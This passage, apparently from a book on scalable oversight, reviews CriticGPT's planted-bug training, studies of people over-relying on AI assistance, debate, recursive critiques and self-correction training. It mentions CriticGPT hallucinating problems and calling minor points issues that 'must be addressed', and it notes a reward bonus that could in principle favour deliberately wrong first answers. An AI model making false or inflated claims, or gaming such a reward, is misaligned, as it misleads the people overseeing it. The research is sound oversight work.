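McAleese and colleagues kept the basic task from OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries, but used a larger model, trained it with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and took almost all their questions and answers from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. They chose code partly because it is easier to check whether a reported bug is real than whether a complaint about a conversation is fair, and partly because OpenAI hoped to build an AI assistant for alignment research, which would probably write a lot of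 code.

### Planting bugs

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a process called tampering. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

In one example, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer contains the expression

[[] for _ in range(n)]

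which creates n separate empty lists. The contractor replaces it with

 * n

which looks equivalent and gives the same result when printed. But the new version repeats a single list n times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

Contractors also had to check that the bug was hard to find. They ran a critic on the altered program, at first ChatGPT and later an early version of CriticGPT. If it caught the bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to insert a subtler one. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team.

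OpenAI had planted flaws in 2022 to test whether the extra problems that contractors reported were real. For CriticGPT, planted bugs made the training data more reliable. A contractor who compares critiques of an unaltered program may be unable to verify an obscure claim, or may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed, so style can sway the rating. But a contractor who has just planted a bug can easily tell which critiques mention it. Planting bugs also helped because many of ChatGPT's programs had no serious bug, and a critic would learn little from them.

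Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed considerably more when the program had a planted bug and they could read its description.

McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons for unaltered programs. These critics did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, probably because the ratings for these comparisons were less consistent and produced a worse reward model. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main results because GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this test.

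A program can also contain bugs that nobody planted. In the paper's illustration of tampering, ChatGPT's answer includes a second function, "reverse_list", which returns the list without its last item instead of reversing it. A critic that reported only this bug would be right but would get no credit for finding the planted one. Contractors therefore could not rate a critique only on whether it mentioned the planted bug.

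### Ratings and training

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor gave each critique a score from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
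- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the other critiques?

Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful.

The separate questions were useful because a critique can be good in one respect and bad in another. One critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another might contain only two minor but accurate complaints. OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, but the contractors had to decide how to weigh these qualities against each other.

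Training then followed the same steps as ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learned to predict the contractors' overall ranking of the critiques. The critic's training therefore reflected how the contractors weighed false claims against real discoveries. The reward model also learned from ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT's answers.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, so McAleese and colleagues could use ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, as a baseline.

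### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning increased the share of the critic's claims that were true, but the critic also left out more real problems. To get longer critiques while limiting false claims, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

Each critique consists of highlighted passages from the program, with a comment on each. The search forces the model to begin by highlighting a passage, draws four possible continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model highlight another passage in each of these two critiques and draws four continuations of each. The search again keeps the best two of these eight and repeats the process twice more. Over four rounds, this produces

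4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28

candidate critiques. The search finally selects the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward-model score of 2.0, and a longer one with four highlights scores 1.4. With a length modifier of 0.2, their totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the shorter critique wins. With a modifier of 0.5, the totals are 3.0 and 3.4, and the longer one wins. OpenAI can therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it.

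McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four (the default) or five highlights. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they were still less precise than CriticGPT's.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI has since balanced the two kinds of error in other settings. Automated checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. A reviewer whose comments people read should make fewer false claims, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. CriticGPT falls between the two, since people read its critiques but the ratings those people give are meant for training.

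### What the critic found by itself

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs with known bugs. One set contained planted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. The other contained naturally occurring bugs, taken from cases where someone rating ChatGPT's code had given it a low score and identified a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

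Contractors also reviewed these programs without help. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Programs | Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first |
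|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Model and unaided person | more than 80% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT and unaided person | 62.8% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Natural bugs | Person with CriticGPT and unaided person | 60.4% |

A score of 50% would mean raters had no preference. The three results for natural bugs have standard errors of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the preferences are clear but moderate.

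CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors who planted them had looked for bugs that a model would sometimes miss. They designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT, so comparing it with CriticGPT may be slightly unfair to ChatGPT.

The contractors who reviewed the code were representative of the people who trained ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely outperform the models. They attributed the contractors' lower performance mainly to their shorter reviews. The contractors also didn't know some Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. If review length was the main reason, part of the models' advantage came from making more claims, which also increased their rate of false ones.

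People's critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than those of either model. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate "quite high". For example, when it reviewed the program for opening files in "/safedir", CriticGPT correctly objected to the "startswith" check but also made two less useful comments. It complained that the program opened files only for reading, which the task allowed, and warned that an error message might reveal sensitive information. It ended by saying that all these issues "must be addressed", though only the faulty check was clearly serious.

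Other false claims are harder to recognise. In reviewing a program that encrypts messages, CriticGPT wrote that the code should have imported a library under the name "Cryptodome" instead of "Crypto". It also wrote that the program discarded the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues report that at least one of the comments was a hallucination. The complaint about the tag is sound, but the one about the name is probably a hallucination, because the library, pycryptodome, uses the name "Crypto" by default. A contractor who didn't know the library could easily believe that complaint.

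CriticGPT's training on planted bugs also did not fully carry over to natural ones. Without the search procedure, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to ignore kinds of errors that contractors rarely planted. It had also received less training than ChatGPT. When McAleese and colleagues compared it with a version of ChatGPT trained at a more similar scale, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs.

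McAleese and colleagues also revisited the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between a model's ability to detect that an answer is flawed and its ability to state the flaw. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a program, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these cases. The classifier was therefore a poor measure of what the models could recognise, and they left the gap for future work.

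### Answers that someone had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated as flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that had been rated flawless.

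These figures suggest that the critic was useful, but not that critiques made people four times better at finding problems. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a second look at answers rated flawless, without that selection. If the critic flagged 250 out of 1,000 answers and contractors confirmed 24% of its reports, they would find 60 poor answers. A second review of all 1,000 would be expected to find 6%, which is also 60. The critic would have saved contractors 750 reviews without helping them find more poor answers.

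This test also had no planted flaws, so the contractors could have accepted some convincing but false criticisms. Even so, directing people to the answers most likely to be flawed is useful. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, people were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer hallucinated problems.

### A person and the critic together

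To study people working with CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained the critic's comments. The contractors could keep, delete or edit them and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones.

Contractors with this help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than those without it. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. Contractors without help still made the fewest false or trivial claims. When CriticGPT's length setting was changed so that it made spurious claims at a similar rate to the team, its critiques were less comprehensive than the team's.

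Contractors mostly used the form to filter the critic's claims rather than to report bugs it had missed, which helps explain these results. Deleting a false comment makes a review more precise, but only adding a comment can reveal a missed bug.

This filtering did not make the critiques noticeably more popular overall. Raters preferred the team's critiques to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's own critiques. The difference is within the margin of error, and neither comparison was directly between the team and the model. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the team's result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often a second contractor preferred the team's critique, not a measure of its accuracy.

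Filtering works only if people can tell which comments are true, which can be hard even for experts. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about a later OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate that reviewer also found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Contractors in the CriticGPT experiment might therefore have deleted some valid comments or kept some false ones. OpenAI acknowledged that people sometimes made rating mistakes after reading about a hallucinated problem.

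The form also makes it hard to tell how much the contractors learned from the critic. A contractor who submitted it unchanged would get credit for every bug the model had found, even without understanding the comments. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well a person and a model review code together, but weaker evidence of how well the person can judge the code afterwards.

McAleese and colleagues did try to measure directly whether critiques improve human judgement. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, with one solution in each pair passing the tests and the other failing. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not help them significantly.

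This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to get pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but the critic was an early version without the search procedure and had only one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspected that it had too little computation to find these bugs, and thought that better critics might make the test useful. The result resembles OpenAI's 2022 finding that critiques helped people list more flaws but did little to improve their choice between two summaries. RLHF relies heavily on such choices, so a critic that finds more bugs won't necessarily improve the training data to the same degree.

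### Limits and later use

The programs were short, with answers in the training data averaging about 300 to 400 tokens, and the critic could not look at other files or explore a larger codebase. It also wrote only one critique, so a contractor who doubted a claim couldn't ask the critic to explain or defend it.

At least one person already knew about each bug in both test sets, because contractors had either planted it or caught it while rating ChatGPT. The experiment shows that a critic can find bugs that another person is likely to miss, which would help with ordinary human error. It provides much less evidence about bugs that no person would find unaided, which scalable oversight ultimately needs to address. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant subtle bugs more like those that models make naturally, but left this for later work. They also did not release their dataset,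 so other researchers cannot repeat the evaluation on the same programs.

The most important question left untested was whether ratings made with a critic's help would produce a better ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting RLHF ratings and planned to scale up the work. MIT News reported that MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Wired it might lead to "big jumps in individual capabilities" and might be a step towards more effective feedback in the long run.

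OpenAI's assessment of CriticGPT had become more modest by December 2025, when Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it had shaped the methods behind the company's newer code reviewer but had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were discussing a tool for software engineers and did not say whether contractors had ever routinely used critics when rating ChatGPT's answers.

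## Later trials of critiques shown to people

Most of the CriticGPT experiment measured the quality of a review, not whether the reviewer reached the right verdict. Most later trials have used questions with known answers, so researchers can separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong.

This separation matters because help can raise accuracy without making anyone better at catching errors. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions. With its help, people answer correctly on a share q₁ of those questions and on a share q₀ of the rest. Their overall accuracy is

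a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀.

If people simply agree with the model more often, q₁ rises and q₀ falls. When the model is usually right, their accuracy can go up even though they miss more of its errors. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it weakens oversight, which depends mainly on q₀.

### Checking facts with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers decide whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. High-quality human raters had already labelled the 1,918 sentences, and these labels served as the ground truth, though they were human judgements too.

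The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Its explanations of why a claim was false were critiques. Nine groups of workers saw different versions of this output, and a tenth group worked unaided. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain, where its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time.

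Accuracy rose significantly only when workers saw the search results and quoted evidence without an explanation or verdict. These workers were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

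Workers who also saw the explanations and verdicts were about 85% accurate when the fact-checker was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate. This form of help, the one most like a critique, mainly made people agree with the fact-checker, even though they were warned that its verdict could be incorrect.

Jain and colleagues also tried sending only uncertain cases to people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the valid runs agreed. By itself, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided workers. When unaided workers decided the 280 uncertain sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, because the workers did better on the uncertain ones. They chose the confidence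 cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people deciding the uncertain cases could see the evidence. Some of this further gain may have come from practice, since these workers could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided ratings came from the first round. By a later round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped workers significantly, and seeing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain cases.

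### Choosing among a model's answers

Two studies from 2026 tested whether these results extend to other tasks. They mostly gave people help other than critiques, but they measured over-reliance on a much wider range of questions, all with reference answers.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions about science, long texts, factual knowledge and detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

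Sending the model's uncertain cases to unaided people added only 0.4 points to the model's 68.9%, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size. People usually did worse than the model on these cases, whereas in the fact-checking study they had done better.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some participants saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. When the most common answer among three people was used, accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 61.7% with it.

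That small change concealed two larger ones. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions it got right, which were 65.3% of the total, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The overall change was therefore

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points.

A second method split each question into smaller ones and let people edit Gemini's answers to them. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People were also worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents when they had help. They identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

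Seeing alternatives did little to prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test about values. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't simply have been following its ranking, and the wrong answer may have been more plausible.

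Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the changes. They also sorted the questions using separate answers from each model, which could differ from what participants saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when writing those separate answers but not when helping people.

### Arguments for both answers

Showing people arguments for both answers might keep them from deferring too readily to one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

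With GPT-3.5's help, people answered 71% of the questions correctly, but they would have got 75% by always accepting the answer it gave when asked directly. Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but those who read them did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong when asked directly. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

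Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy would stop helping once the model could correctly answer every question they could.

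Other trials compared debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice left it at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The debate group had started well below that level, which left more room for improvement. When AI models judged the debates instead, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that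 drop was not statistically significant.

These results favour hearing an objection and a reply over one persuasive case. They don't show that debate is better than supplying evidence alone. In the fact-checking study, workers who saw opposing arguments showed no over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than unaided workers and may have ignored the arguments.

Prompting people to think more critically doesn't reliably help either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people had to spot errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Prompts about the plan's assumptions worked better than "what if" prompts, but neither kind was significantly better than no prompt.

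### Critiques of critiques

People who can't judge a critique reliably might still be able to judge a critique of that critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level makes judging easier. In their experiments, a critique compares two answers to a question and ends with the critic's own answer. A second-level critique compares two such critiques, with the original answers also available, and a third-level critique does the same with two second-level critiques.

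The researchers first tested this with people at every level. They recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Each task had 64 questions, all with answer keys. A second-level critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much total work as five separate answers. For a fair comparison, the researchers also took majority votes that required about the same total work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

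| Task | One answer | One critique | Vote among critiques | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and people generally became more confident. But the advantage over a vote among critiques ranged from 0 to 4 percentage points, and even 4 points is fewer than three questions out of 64. The researchers tried a third level on two tasks, and it beat the best comparable vote by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English. Judging a critique may be somewhat easier than writing one, but much of the improvement came from having more people work on each question.

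The same people then judged work by two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions. The table shows their accuracy as they received more of the models' work.

| Task and model | No help | Two answers | Answers and critiques | Second-level critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
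| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding its critiques helped in three of four cases and hurt in the other, while adding another level hurt in three of the four. These results give little support to the idea that people can keep supervising a stronger model by moving up one level at a time.

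People were usually a few points more accurate than the model work they were judging, so they may have been doing more than copying it. But overall accuracy doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes. In English, people who saw the larger model's answers scored 67.2%, close to the model's own 65.6%, so they could have reached that score mainly by agreeing with it.

When no people were involved, critiques at any level rarely improved on the models' first answers in tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. On difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly with each level, but the researchers had selected questions it often got wrong, so a fresh attempt might have improved its score anyway.

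The model also depended heavily on the answers it was judging. Its critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when both were wrong.

### Feedback to peer reviewers

The largest trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to comment on peer reviews written by people for ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The comments included requests to clarify vague criticisms, pointers to where a paper might already answer a question, and warnings about unprofessional remarks. A separate step removed nitpicks and inaccurate comments before reviewers saw them. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the papers' authors never saw it.

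The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to receive none. They sent feedback on only 18,946 of the first group, mainly because the system judged many of the others good enough already. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% changed their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Even if nobody had changed the reviews that were assigned feedback but didn't get any, the rate for the whole assigned group would have been 22.4%, so the feedback clearly prompted more revisions.

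Assigning feedback to reviews made them 14 words longer on average. Reviewers who received feedback and then revised lengthened their reviews by 80 words on average, but that figure doesn't measure the feedback's effect. These reviewers chose to revise and tended to have submitted early, so they may already have been more conscientious.

The evidence on quality is narrower. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had selected reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and they didn't compare these with reviews revised without feedback. The result suggests that reviews improved when their writers adopted most of the suggestions, but it doesn't show how much the average review assigned to receive feedback improved.

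Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers assigned feedback, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer replies themselves. Papers with at least one review assigned feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had no answer key for whether a review's criticisms were correct, so it can't show whether reviewers judged papers more accurately. In one example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. After receiving feedback that the paper already appeared to include results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was more specific, but not necessarily a better reason to accept or reject the paper.

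## Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to correct itself

The loops that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 relied on prompts alone. In September 2024, other researchers at Google DeepMind tried training a model to correct itself. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), presented SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving its answer on a second attempt. Training requires problems with known answers, but the trained model gets no outside information when it revises.

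Between attempts, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct any error. It doesn't have to write a critique. In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). It multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, then wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, which gives 24 and the correct answer, 3. It doesn't explain the mistake in its first solution.

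### Why examples of corrections were not enough

The obvious way to teach self-correction is to fine-tune a model on examples of it. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. One method, STaR, trained the model on its own successful corrections. Another, Pair-SFT, trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

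The table shows the results on 500 test problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
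| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning mostly taught the models to do less damage. With right answers added, Pair-SFT never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Part of the problem is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, on code, a model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's faulty programs almost as often as one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

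The models also learned to make only superficial changes, or none. Fresh examples don't solve this problem. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer as by correcting a mistake.

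### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first makes that shortcut harder to take. In its first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to change its answers. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, a model that corrects a wrong answer receives a reward of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. It receives 2 for being right both times, 0 for being wrong both times, and 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

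As written, this formula rewards fixing a mistake more than never making one, so a model could in principle get a higher reward by getting its first answer wrong. There was no clear sign that this happened. On MATH, 60.0% of first attempts were right whether or not training included the bonus.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe's gain of 4.4 percentage points between attempts was the first significantly positive result for intrinsic self-correction. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from just under 10% to 14.5%, while the share of correct first answers that it made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between SCoRe's gain and the original model's loss of 11.2 points, so most of it comes from eliminating that loss.

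A model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once is a stricter comparison, and it got 61.8% right. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain between attempts, but these differences are also only about ten problems.

The results on code were stronger. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on one set of Python problems and tested on HumanEval, improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. Without the training, it improved from 53.7% to 56.7%.

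Kumar and colleagues also addressed the objection that a second attempt uses extra computation. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, a majority vote among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first attempts and half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points. Both Gemini models are now several generations old, and the researchers trained them for only one round of revision.

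### Checking moves into the reasoning

SCoRe kept the answer and its revision separate, whereas reasoning models check their work and backtrack within one long text that they write before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents how this behavior developed in a model called R1-Zero.

DeepSeek started with a model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions and gave it problems in maths, code and logic. The prompt told it to think about the problem first and then answer. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. Each response's reward r became a score relative to the others:

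A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If all 16 responses have the correct format and four are right, each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't score individual checks, but if responses that contain checks are right more often, the model will learn to check more.

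R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and ten words that DeepSeek took as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. If that figure is a raw count, some of the increase reflects the longer responses. The list includes "but" and "however", which don't necessarily show that the model is checking its work.

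DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", when the model began using "wait" much more often. In the published example, R1-Zero is solving an equation with nested square roots when it interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the beginning. The printed excerpt then repeats the same first step, squaring both sides, so it doesn't show the model correcting an error. The use of "wait" rose sharply after about step 8,000 of training, close to when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

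### Where the checking came from

R1-Zero's training doesn't show that it was derived from the critique loops, because the prompt contained no instruction to write a critique and the reward didn't depend on one. SCoRe's connection to previous work is much clearer, since Kumar and colleagues compare it with Self-Refine and cite OpenAI's 2022 experiment as an earlier attempt to train models on revisions.

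Reinforcement learning may not have created the checking either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran DeepSeek's starting model on 500 maths problems and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different points in their initial training on text by giving them flawed reasoning followed by "Wait,", and found that they could already recognise mistakes. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the use of "wait" to the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, which could include self-correcting solutions written by people or by other models. The most likely explanation is that R1-Zero had learned to imitate such writing, and the reward then made it more common.

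DeepSeek did encourage checking in the released model, DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of reasoning examples, preferring reasoning that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects these engineering choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Does the visible checking improve answers?

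Reasoning models check their work and are more accurate than earlier models, but the checking may not explain the higher accuracy. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, then compared the first of these answers with the final one.

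More than 90% of the reflections between successive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

This method misses any checking before the first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the correct answer becomes likely, when the model is still exploring, from one that comes afterwards, when it is usually double-checking. Kang and colleagues show that double-checking adds little, but if a model catches a slip halfway through a calculation, this method would record a good first answer and miss the correction.

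Kang and colleagues also studied what models learn from reflective reasoning. They cut off correct solutions after the first through sixth appearances of an answer, then fine-tuned two models on equal amounts of text for each cutoff point. Models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better correction for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions show more ways of approaching a problem.

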